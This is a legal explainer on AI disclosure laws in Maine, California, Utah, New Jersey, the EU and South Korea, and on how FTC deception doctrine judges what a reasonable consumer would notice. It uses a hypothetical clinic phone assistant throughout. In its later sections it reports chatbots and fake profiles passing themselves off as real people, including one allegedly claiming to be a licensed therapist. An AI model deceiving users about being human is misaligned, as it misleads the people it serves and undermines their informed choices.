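# AI disclosure laws that depend on what an ordinary person would notice

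## When must people be told that they are dealing with an AI?

AI disclosure laws require businesses and other organizations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, or when a text, image or recording is AI-made. California passed an early one in 2018, aimed at automated accounts on the internet. New Jersey, Utah, Maine, the European Union and South Korea have since adopted their own. Many of these laws either apply only where an ordinary person would otherwise take the AI for a human, or make an exception where the AI is obvious. The reach of such a law therefore depends on what ordinary people notice, which changes as AI systems sound and write more like humans.

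A medical clinic's telephone line gives a concrete case. When a patient calls, an AI assistant picks up, asks for a name and the reason for the visit, offers free times and confirms the booking. Suppose the clinic can buy the assistant in three versions:

- The *robotic version* speaks in a flat synthetic voice. Callers know within a sentence that no human is on the line.
- The *flawed version* has a natural voice and easy phrasing, but it slips. It pauses a little too long before answering, puts the stress on the wrong part of a street name, or repeats a confirmation word for word. Some callers notice and others do not.
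- The *indistinguishable version* makes no such slips. Callers cannot tell it from a receptionist.

All three run on the same generative AI model, software that composes its replies instead of reading them from a script. They book appointments equally well and differ only in how they sound. None announces that it is an AI unless the clinic sets it up to do so.

### Basic terms

A *disclosure duty* is a legal duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI or looking at AI-made content. Its *trigger* is the condition that makes the duty apply. A trigger can be a plain fact, such as the use of a bot to sell goods, or a judgment about how the AI seems to people.

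An *ordinary-person test* is a legal test that depends on what a typical member of the public would notice or believe. American law usually uses the *reasonable consumer*, a consumer acting reasonably under the circumstances. EU law uses the *average consumer*, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. A court applying either standard to the clinic would consider what such a consumer would believe about the call, even if the actual caller believed something else.

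Three questions about any disclosure law are easy to run together:

- Does the duty apply at all? This is the question of the trigger.
- If it applies, is the notice good enough? A law may fix the wording, the moment or the medium.
- If the notice is missing or inadequate, who can do something about it? Some laws leave enforcement to a public authority, while others let the affected person sue.

These questions can have different answers. A duty to disclose may well apply to the clinic's telephone line. If the clinic mentions its AI assistant only in its website's terms of use, that notice may fail because callers never see the website. Even then, a caller who feels deceived may have no right to sue. Most of what follows concerns what triggers the duty, because that is the part that depends on what an ordinary person would notice.

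These statutes add to general consumer law. According to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026), a law firm's comparison of state rules, the Federal Trade Commission Act already calls for disclosure where a chatbot's presence is unexpected and material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct. The statutes are narrower than the Act's rule in some respects and broader in others.

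### Duty if a reasonable person would be misled

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025), in force since September 2025, is the plainest example. It bars a person from using an AI chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade and commerce in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer into believing" that they are dealing with a human. The use is allowed if the business notifies the consumer, clearly and conspicuously, that they are not engaging with a human being.

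The definition of a chatbot covers "textual or aural communications", so it includes the clinic's telephone assistant. The phrase about other computer technology means that the system need not be generative AI, or AI at all. A cleverly recorded script that fooled callers would count. The test applies to the *manner* of use, which includes more than the voice. If the clinic had the flawed version introduce itself as "Anna at the front desk", it would be easier to argue that the call may mislead.

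The word "may" also affects what a plaintiff has to prove. DLA Piper reads the Maine law as not requiring a plaintiff to show that the bot actually misled a consumer or that anyone was injured. The statute does not say this explicitly, so the reading rests on "may" and on the hypothetical consumer. It is a natural reading, because a legislature that wanted proof of actual deception would be unlikely to base the duty on what might happen to a reasonable consumer. A private plaintiff could still face other hurdles. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) points out that the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, through which the law operates, contains only a limited private right of action.

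The *Model State Law* from the consumer group Public Citizen explicitly treats the practice as unfair or deceptive "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled, deceived, or damaged thereby". It is also stricter than Maine's law. A business can breach the model law by giving no clear notice, but it can also do so after giving notice if the consumer "may otherwise reasonably believe" that a human is on the line. Suppose the clinic's indistinguishable version opens with a hurried "you're through to our AI assistant" and then talks for four minutes like an experienced receptionist. A caller who missed the opening words might reasonably believe that a human was speaking, and the clinic could be liable under the model law's wording despite the announcement.

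Mayer Brown's *(A)Identify Yourself* (2025) describes bills of this kind that were before legislatures in 2025 in Alabama, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine and Massachusetts. All of them depend on whether a reasonable person or consumer may be misled. The Illinois and Massachusetts bills expressly made actual deception irrelevant. Alabama's bill included the second route to liability. Maine's bill, as introduced, had a slightly narrower version, under which a business would have been in breach if the consumer "reasonably believes" that a human is present. The enacted Maine law drops that route, so a business that gives a clear and conspicuous notice complies with the section even if some callers still think they spoke to a person.

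California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies a similar test to companion chatbots, which are systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking it is human. On its face, this is harder to satisfy than Maine's "may mislead," because being misled must be the expected result and not just a possibility, although courts could read the two alike.

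SB 243 does not cover the clinic's assistant in any version, because the definition excludes bots used only for customer service or a business's operational purposes. It is still a useful comparison because it drops the reasonable-person test when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then disclose that the user is interacting with AI and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. For example, if a companion app's character is an obvious cartoon robot, an adult might be owed no notice, since no reasonable person would take the robot for a human, but a fifteen-year-old whose age the operator knows would still be owed one. If the operator does not know the user's age, only the adult rule applies.

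### Duty unless the AI is obvious

A legislature can also require disclosure by default and make an exception where it would be obvious to an ordinary person that they are dealing with an AI. This report calls such a clause an *obviousness exception*. Article 50 of the EU AI Act contains one, which applies the standard of a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a similar exception for what would be obvious to a reasonable person.

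The change of default matters most in doubtful cases. Maine's law requires disclosure only if the assistant may mislead people, whereas a law with an obviousness exception requires it unless the AI is plain to see. An assistant that leaves people unsure is not obvious, so disclosure is still required. In litigation, the party that relies on an exception commonly has to show that it applies, so the clinic would have to prove that its assistant was obviously an AI.

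Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance if a product or service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI is AI that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a business can be exempt from some or all of these duties if the use of AI is "apparent" or if it uses the AI solely for its own internal purposes. BKL, another Korean firm, translates the first condition as "obvious".

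The exemption is broader than its wording suggests. Shin & Kim explain that the use of AI can be apparent from the name of the product or service, text on the user's screen, the product's exterior, or the output itself. Only the output depends on how the AI performs. A service with "AI" in its name could qualify however lifelike its voice, because the name already tells people they are dealing with an AI. Callers can't see a screen or the product's exterior, so the clinic can rely only on any name they hear and the sound of the voice.

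Even a robotic voice may not make the required fact obvious in Korea, where a business has to disclose that its service runs on generative or high-impact AI. Callers can tell from a flat synthetic voice that no human is speaking, but they may not be able to tell that the service uses generative AI, because old-fashioned telephone menus sound the same and don't use it. This problem doesn't arise in Maine, where a business only has to disclose that the consumer is not engaging with a human being.

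It is also unclear whether a Korean clinic would owe the duty at all. The Act binds AI developers and businesses that use AI to offer AI products or services, but not mere users. Shin & Kim's example of a user is a film producer who puts AI-generated images into a movie. A clinic that buys its assistant from a vendor looks like a user, but it also offers patients a conversational service, as a provider would. Lee (2025), in *S. Korea*, reported that a draft of the implementing decree treated hospitals that use AI as users without duties. If the clinic is classified the same way, the vendor may have to notify the clinic while nobody has to notify the caller.

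### Duty only if the person asks

Utah's *on-request rule* requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it only if the individual asks or otherwise prompts the supplier about it. The rule comes from SB 226, enacted as Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), which took effect on May 7, 2025. The current text is in the state code as Utah Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

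The individual must make a "clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI. "Am I talking to a real person?" would qualify, but "You sound a bit strange today" probably would not, even if the caller who said it had the same doubt. The definition of generative AI narrows the rule further, because it covers only systems that produce "non-scripted outputs" with limited or no human oversight. All three versions of the clinic's assistant meet that definition, but a recorded menu would not, even if an actor voiced it and callers easily mistook it for a live person.

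The rule is stricter for regulated occupations, which are those that require a state license or certification. If an interaction is high-risk, a professional in one of these occupations must "prominently disclose" that the person receiving the services is interacting with generative AI, even if that person doesn't ask. High-risk interactions include those that collect health, financial or biometric data, and those that give personalized medical, legal, financial or mental health advice that someone could reasonably rely on to make a significant decision. The professional must disclose this verbally at the start of a spoken interaction and in writing before a written one.

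It is unclear which of the two rules covers the clinic. Its assistant asks for the reason for the visit, and the answer is health data in the ordinary sense. But the stricter rule covers only AI used "in the provision of regulated services", and a receptionist does not need a license to book appointments. A call that only sets a time probably falls under the on-request rule. If the assistant also asks about symptoms and advises the caller how urgently to come in, there is a strong case that the stricter rule applies.

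An earlier version of the law required disclosure in more cases. In Utah Legislature (2024), the regulated-occupation rule applied whenever a person interacted with generative AI as part of a regulated service, regardless of risk. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) describes the 2025 bills as narrowing the 2024 Act. SB 226 also moved a repeal date to July 1, 2027, but that date applies to the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, a different chapter of the code, and not to the disclosure rules.

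SB 226 includes a safe harbor for businesses that disclose more than the minimum. A business is not subject to enforcement action for breaching the disclosure section if the AI itself clearly and conspicuously discloses, both at the outset and throughout the interaction, that it is generative AI, that it is not human, or that it is an AI assistant. Under the text, this protection covers both failures to answer a consumer's question and breaches of the regulated-occupation rule, although *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, an overview from the law firm Wiley, describes only the first. It is unclear what "throughout" means on a telephone call, where the AI can repeat the disclosure but cannot keep it on screen as a chat window can. The state's Division of Consumer Protection can make rules on which forms of disclosure qualify.

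### Duty only if the operator intends to mislead

Liability under California's 2018 bot law depends on the intent of whoever runs the bot. *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot to deal online with people in the state "with the intent to mislead" them about the fact that it is a bot. The operator must also knowingly set out to deceive them about the communication's content, with the aim of encouraging a sale or purchase or influencing a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable.

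The double requirement excludes many cases. Suppose the clinic buys the indistinguishable version because callers hang up less often when they think a receptionist has answered. That could well be an intent to mislead them about the assistant's identity. But the section does not apply without deception about the content of the call, and here the times offered are available and the booking is real. DLA Piper adds that a specific intent to mislead, for a particular purpose and result, may often be hard to prove.

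The law does not cover the clinic in any case, because an ordinary telephone call is not "online". The definition of that term, repeated in California Legislature's *California AB 410* (2025), a bill to amend the 2018 law, covers public-facing websites, web applications and digital applications. A committee held the bill back on August 29, 2025, according to California Legislature's *Bots* (2025).

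New Jersey's bot law has no intent requirement, though some accounts group it with California's. Cooley, for instance, writes that both states' laws prohibit the use of bots to "knowingly deceive" consumers. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4563*, as introduced, did copy California's intent test almost word for word, but a later print shows those words struck out. The law that the governor approved in January 2020 is the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019). Under it, anyone who uses an online bot to communicate with a person in New Jersey in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise or real estate, or to seek support in an election, must disclose the bot clearly "at the outset of the communication or interaction".

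New Jersey therefore belongs to none of the four groups. Its law has a *capability-independent trigger*, which depends on a fact such as the use of AI, the channel or elapsed time, not on how humanlike the AI seems. The companion-chatbot laws of New York, Washington and Connecticut have the same general kind of trigger. But New Jersey's law, like California's 2018 law, covers only websites and applications, so it does not apply to the clinic's telephone line.

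### What counts as notice, and who enforces it

Laws with similar triggers can differ sharply in what they accept as a notice and in who may act on a breach.

| Law | Required notice | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Maine, 2025 | Clear and conspicuous; no fixed moment | Through the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, with a limited private right of action |
| California SB 243 | Clear and conspicuous; for known minors, also a reminder at least every three hours | Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
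| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In advance; terms of service, an on-screen text or a posted sign can suffice | Fines of up to 30 million won for failure to give advance notice, after a grace period of at least one year |
| Utah SB 226 | An answer on request; for regulated occupations, a prominent notice at the start | Division of Consumer Protection; fines of up to $2,500 per violation |
| California, 2018 | Clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform | No private right of action in the law itself |
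| New Jersey, 2020 | Clear and conspicuous, at the outset | Civil penalties of $2,500, rising to $10,000 from the third offense; the attorney general can seek an injunction |

Whether the clinic that mentions its assistant only in its website terms has done enough would depend on where it operates. South Korea accepts terms of service as a place for the advance notice about the service, but it separately requires the AI's output to be labeled, and for voice assistants the official guidelines, as Shin & Kim summarize them, call for a notice before use that people can hear or read on a screen. In Utah, a professional under the stricter rule would not comply, because the disclosure must be spoken at the start of a spoken interaction. Maine's law doesn't specify when or in what medium to disclose, but a sentence on a web page that the caller never opened is hard to describe as clear and conspicuous.

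An operator can breach SB 243 without misleading anyone, because the duty depends on whether a hypothetical reasonable person would be misled. But only someone who "suffers injury in fact" as a result of the breach can sue, so a user who knew from the first message that they were talking to a chatbot could have no claim. For the 2018 bot law, Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs may instead try to pursue violations under the state's unfair competition statute.

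### The clinic's three assistants under each trigger

The table below shows what each trigger, read literally, means for the clinic if callers receive no notice. To compare the triggers alone, the table leaves out limits on scope. It treats SB 243 as if it covered booking assistants, California's 2018 law as if it covered telephone calls, and the clinic as if it were a business bound by the Korean Act.

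| Trigger | Robotic version | Flawed version | Indistinguishable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May mislead" a reasonable consumer (Maine) | No duty | Probably a duty | Duty |
| Reasonable person "would be misled" (SB 243, adults) | No duty | Uncertain | Duty |
| Known minor (SB 243) | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Unless obvious (EU AI Act) | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | Duty |
| Unless apparent (South Korea) | Uncertain | Probably a duty | Duty |
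| On request (Utah, ordinary transactions) | Only if the caller asks | Only if the caller asks | Only if the caller asks |
| Regulated occupation, high-risk interaction (Utah) | Duty | Duty | Duty |
| Intent to mislead (California, 2018) | No duty without intent | No duty without intent | No duty without intent |

The wording of the ordinary-person tests matters most in the middle column. Suppose 60 of every 100 callers take the flawed version for a receptionist and 40 recognize a machine. Maine's duty applies because a call that misleads most people plainly "may mislead" a reasonable consumer. The European duty also applies, because an assistant that 60 callers failed to recognize can hardly be obvious. Under SB 243's wording, the operator could still argue that a reasonable person listening with ordinary care would have caught the slips, as the other 40 did.

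Suppose that the slips are more frequent and only 15 callers in 100 mistake the AI for a person. The argument that a reasonable person "would be misled" becomes weak. Under Maine's "may" standard, one could still argue that 15 percent of a busy clinic's callers is many people, and the clinic could answer that those callers were not paying reasonable attention. Under an obviousness exception, the parties would dispute whether something can be obvious when 15 people in 100 miss it. None of these statutes sets a percentage, so the answer depends on how courts and regulators define the ordinary person.

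## How do American courts decide what a reasonable consumer would understand?

American courts decide what a reasonable consumer would understand mainly by applying the law of deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has decided for about a century what advertisements and sales pitches convey to the public, and federal courts have reviewed its decisions. State chatbot laws draw on the same cases. Maine, for example, enforces its chatbot law through its Unfair Trade Practices Act, which directs courts to look to federal interpretations of the FTC Act.

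The FTC can try a case before its own administrative law judge or sue in federal district court. After an administrative trial, the commissioners decide the case, and a federal appeals court reviews their findings with some deference. In district court, a judge weighs the evidence independently. Many of the leading cases took the administrative route, so they show what courts allowed the FTC to find, which may differ from what the judges would have found themselves.

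### The three elements of deception

In its *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter to the chairman of a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) drew three elements from the decided cases:

- A business must have made a representation, left something out or engaged in a practice that is likely to mislead.
- The FTC judges it from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
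- It must matter to the consumer's decision, or in legal terms be *material*.

"Likely to mislead" means that the FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled or that the seller had a bad motive. But evidence of the seller's intent can still help the FTC's case. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it.

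Suppose the clinic's emails show that it chose the indistinguishable version so that callers would think a receptionist had answered. California's 2018 bot law requires intent for liability. The FTC Act does not, but the emails would still help show that callers' mistake was reasonable and that it mattered.

### From the credulous consumer to the reasonable one

The law once protected almost anyone who might believe a false claim. In *FTC v. Standard Education Society* (1937), salespeople falsely told customers that they would get an encyclopedia free and pay only for a service that kept it up to date. The price covered both. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order even though an experienced buyer might have recognized the deception. Justice Hugo Black wrote, "Laws are made to protect the trusting as well as the suspicious."

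Seven years later, in *Charles of the Ritz*, a federal appeals court upheld an order against the seller of a "Rejuvenescence Cream". The company objected that no sensible person would expect a cream to make them young again. The objection failed because the law protected a public that included "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous", a court's phrase quoted in the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*.

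The Second Circuit went further in *Gelb v. Federal Trade Commission*, also decided in 1944. The FTC had objected to a claim that a hair dye was permanent, because the dye would not color new growth. The judges doubted that any user could be credulous enough to think it would, but they upheld that part of the order anyway. Under such a standard, even the clinic's robotic version would be risky if a few callers somehow mistook it for a person.

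The FTC itself took a narrower view of deception in *Heinz W. Kirchner* (1963), where it declined to read "invisible" literally in advertisements for an inflatable swimming aid worn under a bathing suit. It reasoned that bakers may sell "Danish pastry" even though "a few misguided souls" may believe it all comes from Denmark. A claim does not become deceptive, the FTC said, just because "an insignificant and unrepresentative segment" of its audience misunderstands it.

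The 1983 statement adopted this approach and quoted the pastry passage at length. Two commissioners dissented. According to the textbook chapter, critics feared that deception would be harder to prove because a message now had to be "likely to mislead" and not merely have a "capacity to deceive". The FTC said it was describing the standard it already used.

The change is smaller than it looks. According to an endnote, an interpretation can be reasonable even if most consumers don't share it, and a material practice is deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". The reasonable consumer is therefore not the statistically typical consumer. If 15 of every 100 callers think the clinic's assistant is a person, the clinic can't win just by showing that the other 85 don't.

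When a business targets a specific group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its examples include children, the elderly and the terminally ill, who might be particularly susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. The rule can also favor the seller, because the FTC would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know. A clinic for patients with memory problems would therefore face a stricter test than a support line for software engineers, even if both used the same AI assistant. The FTC would still consider how a reasonable patient would respond, whereas California's SB 243 applies no reasonable-person test when the operator knows the user is a minor.

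### Net impression

The *net impression* is the overall message that a reasonable consumer would take from a communication, whatever its individual statements say. To find it, the FTC or a court considers everything the consumer sees and hears, including images, tone and layout. If a communication conveys two meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

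A case about mailed checks shows why a message may be misleading as a whole even if its statements are true. Between January 1999 and mid-2000, a group of internet companies sent about 4.4 million mailings to individuals and small businesses. Each contained a check, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Small print on the back stated that anyone who cashed the check agreed to pay a monthly fee for internet access. At least 225,000 recipients cashed or deposited the check, and the companies then added $19.95 or $29.95 a month to their phone bills. Less than one percent of those customers ever logged on.

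In *Federal Trade Commission v. Cyberspace.com LLC* (O'Scannlain, 2006), the Ninth Circuit held that a mailing was deceptive even though its small print was true. The mailing included a check that looked like a refund, and nothing on the front mentioned a contract. The court found the deception so clear that no trial on the point was necessary. It did not require proof that anyone was actually deceived, but it treated customers' failure to use the service as strong evidence that most had not known they were buying it.

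Similar evidence might exist for the clinic, and collecting it would not require a survey. If recordings show callers asking the assistant how its weekend was, or whether it is the same lady they spoke to last time, those questions suggest that the callers thought they were talking to a person.

O'Scannlain also relied on an older case, *Floersheim v. FTC*, which is closer to AI posing as human because it concerned the sender's identity. A private collection company sent debtors forms that displayed the words "Washington D.C." prominently and repeatedly. Without needing an explicit claim, the forms gave the impression that the government was demanding payment, and a small disclaimer did not correct it. Similarly, a voice that breathes, hesitates and introduces itself as Anna could imply that a person is speaking.

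In a policy statement, the FTC (2016) applied its deception test to another kind of mistake about the source of a message, in which readers take an advertisement for news or other independent content. Readers may make this mistake even when they find nothing false in the advertisement's text.

In *Removatron International Corp. v. FTC* (1989), the sellers of a hair-removal machine had run advertisements that gave the common-sense impression that it could remove hair permanently and that science supported the claim. The First Circuit rejected their challenge to the FTC's order. According to the headnotes in *Removatron Appeal*, a disclaimer protects an advertiser only if it is prominent and unambiguous enough to change the apparent meaning of the claims and leave an accurate impression. Accurate statements in other advertisements do not cure a deceptive one.

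The FTC may also look beyond a single message. The law firm Davis+Gilbert describes a complaint in which the agency judged the net impression of a whole series of steps, from a free offer through a quiz to a subscription. If a clinic's website shows a smiling receptionist beside the telephone number, that picture could affect what callers understand when an AI assistant answers.

### When silence misleads

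The clinic's assistant might never say anything about what it is, so the clinic's liability would rest on the omission. An omission is deceptive if it fails to correct a false impression that comes from something else, such as a half-true statement, a product's appearance or buyers' ordinary expectations. It is not deceptive merely because consumers would benefit from the missing information.

In *Peacock Buick*, a case cited in the 1983 statement's endnotes, a dealer sold late-model used cars without revealing how their previous owners had used them. The FTC found that buyers who paid close to list price would likely assume that earlier use had not substantially impaired the cars' value. It could infer this from the setting of the sale.

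In *Leonard Porter*, by contrast, sellers in Alaska offered unmarked craft goods. The FTC's lawyers argued that tourists would think Alaska Natives had made them by hand. The commissioners dismissed the complaint because they would not infer this belief from the goods alone and the lawyers had brought no evidence of what buyers assumed.

The version of the clinic's assistant that callers can't distinguish from a person looks more like *Peacock Buick* today. Most people who hear a natural human voice on a clinic's line would probably assume it belongs to a person, and a judge could probably infer that without a survey. But that inference depends on what callers expect. If most clinics used such assistants and everyone knew it, the FTC might need the kind of evidence that was missing in *Leonard Porter*.

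### When a notice is clear and conspicuous

A business can usually avoid liability by correcting the false impression, as long as people notice and understand the correction. This is the idea behind the *clear and conspicuous* standard, which also appears in most of the state laws described above. The FTC's recent orders commonly require disclosures to be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. Spoken disclosures must have a volume, speed and cadence that let people hear and understand them. An early FTC staff paper on advertising had already begun to adapt the standard to the internet, which combined print, television and radio.

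The older cases reveal several ways in which a notice can fail:

- *People don't read it.* In *Giant Food*, the FTC agreed that very few readers, if any, would take the trouble to read a fine-print disclaimer.
- *The seller distracts from it.* In *Peacock Buick*, the contract stated that buyers did not need credit insurance to obtain financing, but salespeople talked some of them into ignoring it.
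- *Other statements contradict it.* Listerine's maker admitted that its mouthwash would not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held that the admission did not correct the message that Listerine prevents them.
- *It comes too late.* If a seller uses deception to make first contact with a buyer, it may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying.

The clinic's hurried "you're through to our AI assistant" could fail in more than one of these ways. Callers might miss it because they are still working out whether anyone has answered. If the assistant then calls itself Anna and mentions that it has just come back from lunch, it contradicts the notice. A disclosure at the end of the call would come after the caller had explained the reason for the visit.

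However, a small or simple notice is sometimes enough. In *Litton Industries*, the FTC accepted one fine-print note in the company's advertising because it disclosed a qualification "of only limited relevance", but found that another could not correct a deceptive headline about which service agencies a survey had covered. In *D.L. Blair*, the text of a contest advertisement corrected its possibly misleading headline because people had to read the text to enter. A spoken notice that callers must acknowledge before the clinic's assistant continues would have the same advantage.

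### Surveys and the share of consumers who are misled

The FTC can often decide what an advertisement implies by studying the advertisement itself, which lawyers call *facial analysis*. The leading case is the Seventh Circuit's *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). Kraft advertised that each of its cheese slices contained five ounces of milk and linked this to children's need for calcium. The slices did contain that much milk, but processing removed about 30 percent of its calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements falsely implied that a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk and more calcium than most imitation slices.

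Kraft argued that the FTC should have produced evidence of how consumers understood the advertisements. The court disagreed and enforced the order. A case note from the time, *FTC Not Required to Rely on Extrinsic Evidence*, summarizes the holding that the agency may rely on its own reasoned analysis to identify an implied claim.

The FTC can use this power only when the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the face" of the representation, as Sayyed (2026) notes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. Otherwise, it needs outside evidence, such as consumer testimony, expert opinion or a survey. The clinic's indistinguishable version would probably be clear enough to need no such evidence, as in Kraft. With the flawed version, some callers would notice the slips and others would not, so a judge who listened to a recording might not be able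 to tell how the public would hear it. A survey is most useful in cases like this.

Andrews and Maronick (1995) observe that the FTC does not strictly require evidence of how consumers interpret an advertisement but often gives it substantial weight. Much of this evidence comes from *copy tests*, in which researchers show people an advertisement and ask what it conveyed. A careful test has a control group, because some people give a wrong answer whatever they see.

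For the clinic, a researcher might play the flawed version of a call to 200 people and the same call with a prominent AI notice to another 200, then ask both groups who was speaking. Suppose 48 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second answer "a receptionist". The difference of 30 percentage points is a better estimate of the missing notice's effect than the raw 48 percent, because 18 percent made the mistake even with the notice.

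A survey is weak evidence if it tests the wrong thing. In the *Cyberspace.com* case, one of the companies commissioned a study of 256 people who had read the small print on the mailing, and 87.9 percent of them understood it. O'Scannlain explained that the study did not test whether the notice was conspicuous enough to attract their attention. The clinic would make the same mistake if it played its AI notice to people in a quiet room and asked them what it meant.

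No statute or FTC rule sets the share of consumers that a practice must mislead. The best-known figure comes from a 1973 decision on Firestone's "safe tire" advertisements. The Sixth Circuit said it was hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15 percent, or even 10 percent, of the buying public. The court was deferring to the FTC, a decade before the 1983 statement, and its decision does not mean that 10 percent will always be enough. California's courts also use a test with no fixed percentage. In *Lavie v. Procter & Gamble* (2003), a state appeals court asked whether an advertisement was likely to mislead a significant portion of the public or of the consumers it targeted.

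Counting also requires deciding whom to include. In the *Cyberspace.com* case, about 5 percent of the mailings led to a cashed check. Many of the other recipients may have thrown the mailing away unread, so the figure doesn't show what share of attentive readers it misled. The court never calculated that share. It looked at the mailing and at those who had cashed the check, and refused to accept that nearly 225,000 customers had all acted unreasonably.

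### Whether the mistake matters to the consumer

A mistaken belief that an AI is human does not amount to deception unless it is material. The FTC presumes that express claims and intended implied claims are material, and it generally presumes the same of information about health, safety, cost or the central characteristics of a product. In other cases it may ask for evidence, such as a survey, credible testimony or a price difference. If a counseling app charges more to chat with a person than with a bot, that is evidence that its customers care which one they get.

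Information is material if it is likely to affect what consumers do, even if they have no good reason for their preferences. If callers prefer a human receptionist, the FTC need not determine whether a human would have served them any better. Even an objective difference between a person and a machine is not material if it is unlikely to affect what consumers do.

The clinic's case therefore depends on what happens in the call. If the assistant answers "yes" when a caller asks whether it is a real person, that is an express claim, and the FTC would presume that it matters to callers. If the assistant only sounds human while offering appointment times, the clinic can plausibly argue that callers would have booked the same appointment had they known it was a machine. That argument is weaker if the assistant asks about symptoms, because people may disclose less to a machine or trust its advice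 less. It is also weaker if the clinic's records show that callers who recognized the AI tended to hang up.

State chatbot laws can leave out this step. The wording of Maine's law, for example, does not require a mistake that would change what the consumer does.

### Fake profiles and fake messages

The FTC cases closest to AI posing as human involved dating sites and messaging apps. Most of their software was much simpler than a modern chatbot, but users thought they were hearing from real people. The FTC described the practices as follows in its complaints.

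| Case | What was fake | What users could see | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating, 2014 | Computer-generated profiles that sent new users messages of romantic interest | A small "VC" symbol, for "Virtual Cupid" | Settled; $616,165 and a ban on the practice |
| Ashley Madison, 2016 | Profiles of women, created to persuade men to pay for membership | Nothing that clearly marked which profiles were fake | Settled, together with data security charges; $1.6 million |
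| NGL Labs, 2024 | Automated messages that appeared to come from people the user knew | An anonymous message, and an offer to reveal the sender for up to $9.99 a week | Settled; $5 million and a ban on offering the app to minors |

JDI Dating's users could not reply to the messages unless they bought a membership for $10 to $30 a month. The "VC" symbol was visible but useless as a notice, because a user who saw it would have had no reason to think it meant "this person does not exist". On NGL, a teenager might receive a message such as "are you straight?", pay to find out who had sent it, and get only vague hints.

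In September 2025 the FTC similarly accused Sendit, another anonymous messaging app, of sending users messages from fake people. In a private suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleged that the chatbots her teenage son used had presented themselves as real people, including a licensed therapist. A federal judge in Florida let most of the suit proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in early 2026.

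The three cases in the table ended in settlements, so no court decided whether a reasonable consumer would have been fooled or how prominent a notice would have needed to be. They show what the FTC is willing to challenge. Materiality is also easier to show in these cases than in the clinic's, because the customers were paying for contact with a real person. Someone who buys a dating membership to answer a message from a nonexistent woman gets nothing of value, whereas the clinic's caller gets a real appointment.

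### The FTC's 2026 proposal on disclosure

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the deception test to AI companies (FTC, 2026). The commissioners approved it for publication by a vote of two to none, with public comment open until July 31. The statement addresses AI systems that steer their answers toward aims users don't know about, not systems that pass for human. But it bases its standard for adequate disclosure on the general law of net impression, so it is a useful guide to how the agency might assess a notice that a speaker is an AI.

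Under the proposal, a company could not rely on a disclaimer buried in its terms of service. A one-time notice might also fail. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) gives the example of a disclosure that a company makes once and later moves to the fine print. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that such a notice may not suffice if the company's later marketing obscures it and the misleading net impression remains.

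According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the more a disclosure conflicts with consumers' reasonable expectations, the more prominent and persistent it would have to be. Sayyed, who criticizes much of the proposal, considers this part faithful to the 1983 statement. The rule also fits *Litton*, where fine print was enough for a minor qualification but not for one that contradicted the headline.

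Under this approach, the clinic would have to do little for the robotic version, because a notice would only confirm what callers can hear. The indistinguishable version would need much more. Its opening announcement might have to be slow and unmistakable, and the assistant might have to repeat it if callers began to treat it as a person. A law that simply requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice could therefore still involve the ordinary-person test. Even when everyone agrees that the duty applies, a court that follows the FTC's approach would have to decide whether the notice changed what a reasonable caller believed.

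Such a sliding scale requires evidence of what people expect, and that evidence is easy to misread. According to a figure the FTC cited, more than 90 percent of the time users accept AI answers without checking them. Sayyed objects that this may show that people rely on AI, but not what they believe about how companies design it. By the same reasoning, callers who readily book appointments with the clinic's assistant do not necessarily think it is human, since they might do the same if they knew it was an AI.

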